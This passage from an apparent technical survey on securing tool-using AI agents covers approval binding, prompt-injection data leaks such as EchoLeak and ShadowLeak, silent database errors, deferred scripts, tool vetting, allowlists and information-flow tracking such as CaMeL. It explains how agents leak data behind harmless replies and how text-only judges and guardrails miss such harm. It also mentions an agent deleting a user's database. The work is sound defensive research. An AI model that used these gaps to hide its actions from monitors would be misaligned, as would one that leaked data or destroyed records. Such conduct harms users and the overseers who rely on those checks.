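An operator can also require the user to approve every transfer. The wrapper can enforce this exactly, because a matching approval either exists or doesn't. But it can't make the user read the request or assess it well, so the rule still depends on the user's fallible judgment.

A rule that requires the user's approval can be weak even if the user is careful. When approval is just a "yes" in the chat, the software has to decide what the yes covers. Yu and colleagues found that 66.3% of the calls an unguarded airline agent made that changed something broke the confirmation policy under a strict reading. The figure was 36.8% under a looser reading that accepts confirmation for a batch of calls.

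LeanGuard accepts an approval only for the exact call that the user saw, and only once, so approval to pay the plumber $180 can't authorise $1,800 or a second payment of $180. NOMOS also uses up an approval when a call runs, so the user has to approve again if a payment fails for technical reasons. When Yu and colleagues replayed successful conversations, NOMOS would have refused five of the six calls to one tool, mainly for this reason.

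The software should supply the details on the approval screen, because a model that an attacker controls could describe a transfer misleadingly. LeanGuard's design includes such a screen, but in the τ²-bench tests another model replaced it and inferred from the conversation whether the customer had agreed. The audit of flagged runs found cases where that model had recorded the agreement wrongly.

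The customers in these tests were simulated too. The results show how to tie an approval to a particular call, but not how often a real person would approve a payment they should refuse. An operator can measure this by adding harmless test requests that reviewers should refuse and counting how many they approve. By the calculation given earlier for judges, reviewers would have to refuse every one of about 59 different test requests to show that they miss at most 5%. Even then, the result would apply only to real requests that resemble the test ones.

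The length of the queue matters too. In the earlier example with a million calls a day, reviewing the judge's 10,094 blocks at 30 seconds each would take 84 hours. When the judge screened only transfers, one person could review its 194 blocks in about an hour and a half.

Naik and colleagues shorten the review queue by sending each blocked call back to the agent with an explanation. A person steps in only after the agent has used up its retries, and sees the full history and every earlier objection. This gives the reviewer much more information than a bare request to approve a payment. But the reviewer sees only calls that the checks have blocked, and so can't catch what a weak rule permits.

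## Side effects that the text does not show

A person who reads every reply can still be wrong about what the email assistant did. Its report that it paid the plumber $180 could read the same if it had paid a fraudster whose account number had replaced the plumber's in the address book, or if it had paid the plumber twice because the bank's first confirmation got lost.

The effect of a tool call depends on the tool's code, the arguments and the state of the world when the code runs, while the model's reply depends on the text in its context. If an agent pays a plumber by name and the bank returns the same confirmation each time, the model may well write the same reply. Even a good judge that reads only replies then has to give them the same score. Checking the arguments may not help either, since the account number stored under the plumber's name can change between two identical calls.

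Text checks miss side effects for several reasons, and the record that would reveal the effect varies from case to case. The table gives an invented example for each reason.

| Why text checks miss it | What the reply shows | What happened | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading also sends something | A summary of a web page | The request for a page carried private data to its owner | Log of outgoing requests |
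| A permitted change was wrong | A booking is cancelled | The airline's rules forbade the cancellation | The database before and after, checked against the rules |
| The change matters in a later session | A summary of an email | The assistant saved a new account number for the plumber | History of changes to memory, settings and permissions |
| The action hasn't happened yet | A backup script is ready | The script will delete files when it runs on Friday | List of scheduled jobs, and a log of what the script does |
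| Each call is harmless alone | A project page is up to date | Customer records went from a private database to an outside service | Record of where each piece of data came from and went |
| The tool's description leaves something out | A PDF converted to text | The converter also sent the document to its developer | Trace of the tool's own file and network operations |

### Reads that also send

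An agent with permission only to read web pages can still leak data. To fetch a page, the software has to send a request to the server that hosts it, and that request can contain data. An app also sends a request when it displays an image stored on someone else's server. The agent's reply may contain no sign of the leak.

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent leaked data while its reply looked normal. The user always asked for a summary of a web page. In 480 runs, the page contained instructions to send private data elsewhere, and the agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of them (88%). In 95% of those 423 runs, the user still got a harmless-looking reply. The agent never contacted that server in 120 runs with ordinary pages.

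The 88% figure probably overstates the risk to a well-built agent. The researchers used one small model, put the private data directly in its context and gave it almost no security instructions. They suggest that more capable models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably, but the researchers didn't test any. The 95% figure is more likely to hold in other setups. An agent can write a correct summary and leak data in the same run, so a good reply is not evidence that the data stayed private.

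In June 2025, the public learned of EchoLeak, a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant with access to a company's emails and documents. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes it as the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system, meaning the victim didn't have to click on anything. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), researchers at Aim Security showed that an email from an outsider could make Copilot retrieve other company data and send it where the attacker could read it. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed it and reported no known attacks on customers.

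A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request that leaked the data could be missing from both the user's browser logs and the employer's network monitoring on staff computers. Operators who rent an agent from another company should ask whether that company records the agent's outgoing requests and lets customers see them.

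### Wrong records without an error

A permitted write can leave a record wrong while every message in the conversation indicates success. In the airline tests by Reddy and colleagues, 78% of the failures they observed with GPT-4o mini left the database wrong without any tool returning an error. The model failed about 70% of its runs, so if the 78% share holds for all of its failures, more than half of all runs ended with a wrong database and no tool error.

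These silent failures include more than broken rules, since a run in which the agent forgot to make a change would also leave the database wrong without an error. The four checks that blocked forbidden calls raised the success rate by 12.4 percentage points, less than a quarter of the estimated silent failures. Most of the rest would need a different remedy.

Running the agent again doesn't solve the problem, because the operator has no signal that a rerun is needed. The agent succeeded in 29.6% of runs, but it would be expected to succeed five times in a row on only 8.0% of the tasks. An operator who sees a task succeed once therefore learns little about the next attempt. The checks raised the share of tasks expected to succeed five times in a row to 26.0%.

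In one airline task, the user gave false information to make a booking look eligible for cancellation. The check used the facts in the airline's database rather than the user's claims. Agents without the check handled this task correctly at most once in 16 runs, while agents with it succeeded in all 16.

When a tool refuses a forbidden change and returns an error, both the agent and a judge can see the problem in the text and respond to it. An operator who controls the tool's code should therefore put the rule in that code if possible.

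### Effects that come later

Some agents keep notes between sessions. Suppose a fraudster's email leads the assistant to save a new account number for the plumber. The assistant summarizes the email accurately, and no money moves during that session. A week later the user asks the assistant to pay the plumber, and it uses the saved number. A judge that reads only one of these sessions doesn't see both the suspicious email and the payment.

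An agent's text may also leave out changes to settings and permissions. For example, the agent might make a private folder public so that a tool can read it, then leave it public after finishing the task. To find such changes, the operator needs a history of every change to memory, settings and permissions, including the source of each saved value. The software could then use the recorded sources to avoid treating an account number from a stranger's email as one the user had supplied.

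A guardrail can also miss harm when an agent writes code now and runs it later. *Agent MechSuits* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that type commands into a computer. It examines the errors that AGrail, a guardrail that uses GPT-4o to judge each step, made on an agent powered by a small Qwen model. In two of the misses it describes, the harm was spread over writing code, setting it up and activating it later, and the step that AGrail judged looked like ordinary file creation.

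Two cases are too few to tell how common such misses are. Most of AGrail's errors were false blocks on harmless steps, such as searching logs, listing files or deleting a file at the user's request. Making the guardrail stricter about individual commands would therefore cause more false blocks, and might still not reveal what a script will do when it runs later.

Luo and colleagues' system, Agent MechSuits, uses a linear probe on the agent's activations. In tests on two models, the probe flagged 12 of 13 and 30 of 31 steps that came just before a harmful one. These test sets contained no harmless steps, so they don't measure false alarms. The probe also did not reliably detect attacks when the harmful instructions arrived through the agent's environment, such as in an email.

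A wrapper can check deferred code when the code attempts an action, provided it can't bypass the wrapper. But a scheduled script that runs with the user's full permissions may be able to do things the agent couldn't. Operators should give such scripts no more access than the agent had, and make sure that revoking the agent's access also stops its scheduled jobs.

### Calls that are harmless one at a time

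A company may let an agent read its customer database and update a project page on GitHub, a code-sharing service. An agent that does both in one task can move customer records outside the company. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) uses this example to explain why its system checks each call against earlier ones. The system permits both tools but blocks the update if data from the database would flow into it.

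They tested the system on 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and 8 with several steps, and it decided all of them correctly. A version without the rules about combinations still decided every single-call scenario correctly but let through four harmful combinations. The test is small, and they designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect score shows mainly that the rules work as intended. The four failures are more informative because they show what is missed when each call is checked individually.

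Rules over sequences of calls can catch combinations that someone anticipated, but longer tasks are harder. An agent might read a customer's record, summarise it, save the summary to a file and upload the file an hour later. By then the call log shows only the upload of an ordinary file. Ravindran and Deochake tested only short sequences and left delayed effects and long chains to future work.

### Tools that do more than they describe

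An agent chooses a tool by its description, which the tool's developer writes. The description may be out of date or deliberately false, and the tool's output will usually look normal either way. If a PDF converter returns the right text, nothing in that text shows the user or the model that the converter also sent the document elsewhere.

ToolGuardian examines a tool before an agent may use it. Ravindran and Deochake tested it on eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones. They made the malicious tools by adding hidden behaviour to real open-source tools while keeping the original descriptions. They then gave ToolGuardian more and more evidence. *System calls* are the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or a network connection. The results below are for the version that uses explicit logical rules.

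| Evidence available | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 50% |
| Plus system calls | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 81% |
| Plus effects seen in a trial run | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 88% |
| Plus analysis of the source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 81% |

With descriptions alone, the system did no better than chance. Observing what the tools did helped a great deal, mostly because the system cleared more of the harmless ones. Adding the source code exposed one more malicious tool but also made two powerful, legitimate tools look dangerous. The last two rows therefore differ by only one tool in overall accuracy, which is too little to show that reading the source code makes vetting worse.

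At the stage that produced the 88%, the system admitted all eight harmless tools only with restrictions, and it gave the same status to the two malicious tools it hadn't rejected. An operator couldn't use the verdict to tell the harmless tools from the malicious ones, so the restrictions would have to be strict enough to contain a malicious tool.

A trial run shows only what the tool does during the trial. Hidden behaviour might depend on a certain input or date, and a tool can change with its next update. Operators can reduce this risk by staying on the version they tested and continuing to log the tool's network connections after the trial.

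### Comparing records before and after

Software can copy the relevant records before a task and compare them with the records afterwards. This would reveal a wrong booking, a new account number in memory, a changed permission or a newly scheduled job. The comparison doesn't use the agent's reply, so a false or careless reply can't hide a change.

A list of differences doesn't show which are correct. Reddy and colleagues could count silent failures because their benchmark includes the correct final state for each task, which an operator won't have. But a request often implies what should change. If the user asks the assistant to pay the plumber, the operator can expect one new payment and one sent email, and can flag a new entry in the address book for review. On a busy system, the software also has to separate the agent's changes from everyone else's.

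The software should show the user this list and supply the details itself, as on an approval screen. For the plumber's invoice, it could show a receipt with the account number and amount taken from the bank's records. A user who knows the plumber's account number could then spot the fraud, though many people won't check.

The comparison can't reveal a leak that changes nothing, such as a web request that sends out private data. It also covers only systems the operator can inspect. For example, a PDF converter may leave every local file unchanged but store a copy of the document on someone else's server.

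### Limiting outgoing connections

An *allowlist* for network connections lets the agent contact only named servers. Lan and colleagues compared this with instructions in the prompt, testing each defence in 30 runs of one type of attack. With no defence, data left in every run.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
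| Warning in the system prompt | 67% | 67% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags | 57% | 57% |
| Network allowlist | 100% | 0% |

The allowlist didn't change what the model tried to do, but it blocked every attempt. Filters that looked for secrets in outgoing requests also let no secrets out, but those results are hard to interpret because the model attempted far fewer leaks with the filters on (23% with one and none with the other). The filters ran outside the model and shouldn't have affected its attempts. Lan and colleagues also found that checking requests one at a time can miss data that leaves in small pieces, so an operator who relies on filters should examine the requests together.

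The attacker's server in this test was not on the list. An allowlist gives less protection if a permitted site forwards requests or lets strangers read what others post there. It is also of little use for a research agent that may visit any website.

The email assistant's allowlist could contain only the bank and the mail server. But a mail server delivers to any address, so an attacker could still receive bank statements by email. The operator would also need to limit recipients, and would again have to choose between blocking the plumber and trusting a fallible judge.

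### Undoing and delaying actions

An agent can work on a copy of the data and apply the changes to the real records only after a check or a person accepts them. This *staged execution* gives the operator time to compare the records before anyone depends on them. An operator can also keep backups and restore the data if something goes wrong, as Lemkin did after Replit's agent deleted his database.

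Both methods work best for records under the operator's control. Restoring a database doesn't recall an email, and a bank may be unable to recover a payment once the recipient has withdrawn the money. Leaked data is worse still, because the operator can't make the recipient forget it. It makes sense to let the agent make easily reversible changes at once and to hold the others for approval.

Delaying an action helps only if someone notices the problem in time. If the software waits ten minutes before sending each email, a user who spots a wrong recipient can cancel it. A silent error may go unnoticed for weeks, and restoring a backup from before the error would then also erase weeks of legitimate changes.

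### Tracking where data came from

*Information-flow tracking* labels each piece of data with where it came from or who may read it, and keeps the label on the data as it moves through the agent's work. The best-known such system for agents is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's idea of keeping the model that plans the work away from untrusted text.

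For the plumber's invoice, CaMeL would work roughly like this:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the email, and writes a short program. The program finds the plumber's email, extracts the amount and account number, makes the payment and sends a confirmation.
2. Another model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the amount and account number.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of the source of each value and checks a security policy before every tool call.

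A line in the email asking for bank statements can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never receives it. But the email can still supply a false account number, and the program will try to pay that account. Only the policy check can stop this, for example by blocking payment to an account taken from an email unless the user confirms it.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where a main agent gives jobs to others. Using CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 12.9% to 0.2%. The paper also shows that protecting each agent separately isn't enough, because text that one agent treats as untrusted can reach another as part of its instructions. Its own version of CaMeL sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, and no attack succeeded against it. Agents completed fewer tasks with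 this version, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

The researchers switched off CaMeL's security policies for these tests, so the low rates apply to attacks that try to add or change steps and don't measure how well CaMeL would stop a payment to a false account number. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching the policies on halved CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

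Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, a program can reveal a secret by *not* changing a value, but CaMeL labels only the changes a program makes. Their system labels every value, and they give a computer-checked proof of *noninterference*, which roughly means that changing a secret doesn't change the odds of anything an unauthorised observer can see. A program can make exceptions, for instance by treating an untrusted value as trusted, but it must state each one explicitly so that people can review it.

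An agent built this way completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its policies turned off, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. This is the most encouraging result for the email assistant, because it suggests that strict tracking doesn't have to halve an agent's usefulness. The result comes from the system's designers and covers one set of tasks, so it needs to be repeated on other kinds of work.

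Strict labels can also bring an agent to a halt. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) give the agent's context a label with two parts, the set *R* of people who may read it and a level of trust *t*. When the agent reads something labelled *(R′, t′)*, the label of its context becomes

*(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))*

so only people allowed to read both may read the result, and the result is only as trustworthy as the less trusted part. Suppose the assistant's context starts out as trusted, with the user, the accountant and the plumber as permitted readers. After the assistant reads a bank statement meant for the user and the accountant, it can't send the plumber anything. After it reads the plumber's email, its whole context counts as untrusted, so a rule that payments need a trusted context would block the payment the user asked for.

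APPA lets the agent open the email in a temporary copy of the conversation. The copy returns only an answer from a fixed list, such as "paid" or "unpaid", and then disappears. The main conversation keeps its label, although a malicious email could still make the copy return the wrong answer. A person or a trusted program can also approve one exact call without relaxing the rules for later ones.

Kravchenko and colleagues observed no successful attacks in 1,320 test runs with APPA in place, and agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their legitimate work. If the runs were independent, the calculation given earlier for judges would put the true success rate of attacks like those tested below about 0.23%.

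APPA does not handle some of the side effects in the first table. It relies on each tool's declaration of what it does, so it wouldn't notice a PDF converter that secretly sends documents to its developer. It also doesn't undo the external effects of actions taken in a temporary copy of the conversation. Its record of past effects includes only calls that reported success, so if the bank's confirmation got lost, a rule against paying the same invoice twice could allow a second payment. LeanGuard avoids this by recording the call before it runs.

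Labels are also only limited help against a wrong change that involves no forbidden flow of data. For example, a user who is allowed to see a booking can ask an agent to cancel it when the airline's rules forbid that. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL's policies apply to individual tool calls and have no natural way to express rules about a whole run. An operator would still need checks like those of Reddy and colleagues.

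### Why some leakage remains

Butler Lampson described the underlying difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer gives private data to a program that someone else wrote and wants to be sure the program can't pass the data on. Blocking its access to files and other programs closes the obvious routes. But the program may legitimately send its owner a bill, and the amount could carry information. The program could also signal by slowing the computer down in a pattern another program can measure. Lampson called routes like the slowdown *covert channels*, because nobody intended them for communication.

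The systems in this section leave some of these routes open. Kravchenko and colleagues exclude timing from their guarantees, and Ravindran and Deochake exclude side channels. Garby and colleagues' proof does not rule out an observer learning something from whether a program finishes. Such exclusions are normal in computer security, because closing every route would mean controlling everything about a program that anyone else can observe.

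A payment can leak information even when it complies with every rule. If the assistant may choose any amount up to $500 in whole cents, there are 50,000 possible amounts, so the choice can carry up to 15.6 bits of information, in principle enough for a four-digit PIN. Lampson proposed letting the customer determine what goes into such channels. The one-time payment permission described earlier would do this for the assistant's payments by fixing the amount.

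An operator can't do this for every delay, error and choice of words. The risk depends on what the assistant has read. An attacker who can extract only a few bits at a time would take a very long time to get a year of bank statements, but could get a password much sooner. Operators should keep passwords and access keys out of the model's context and let the software add them when it executes a call.
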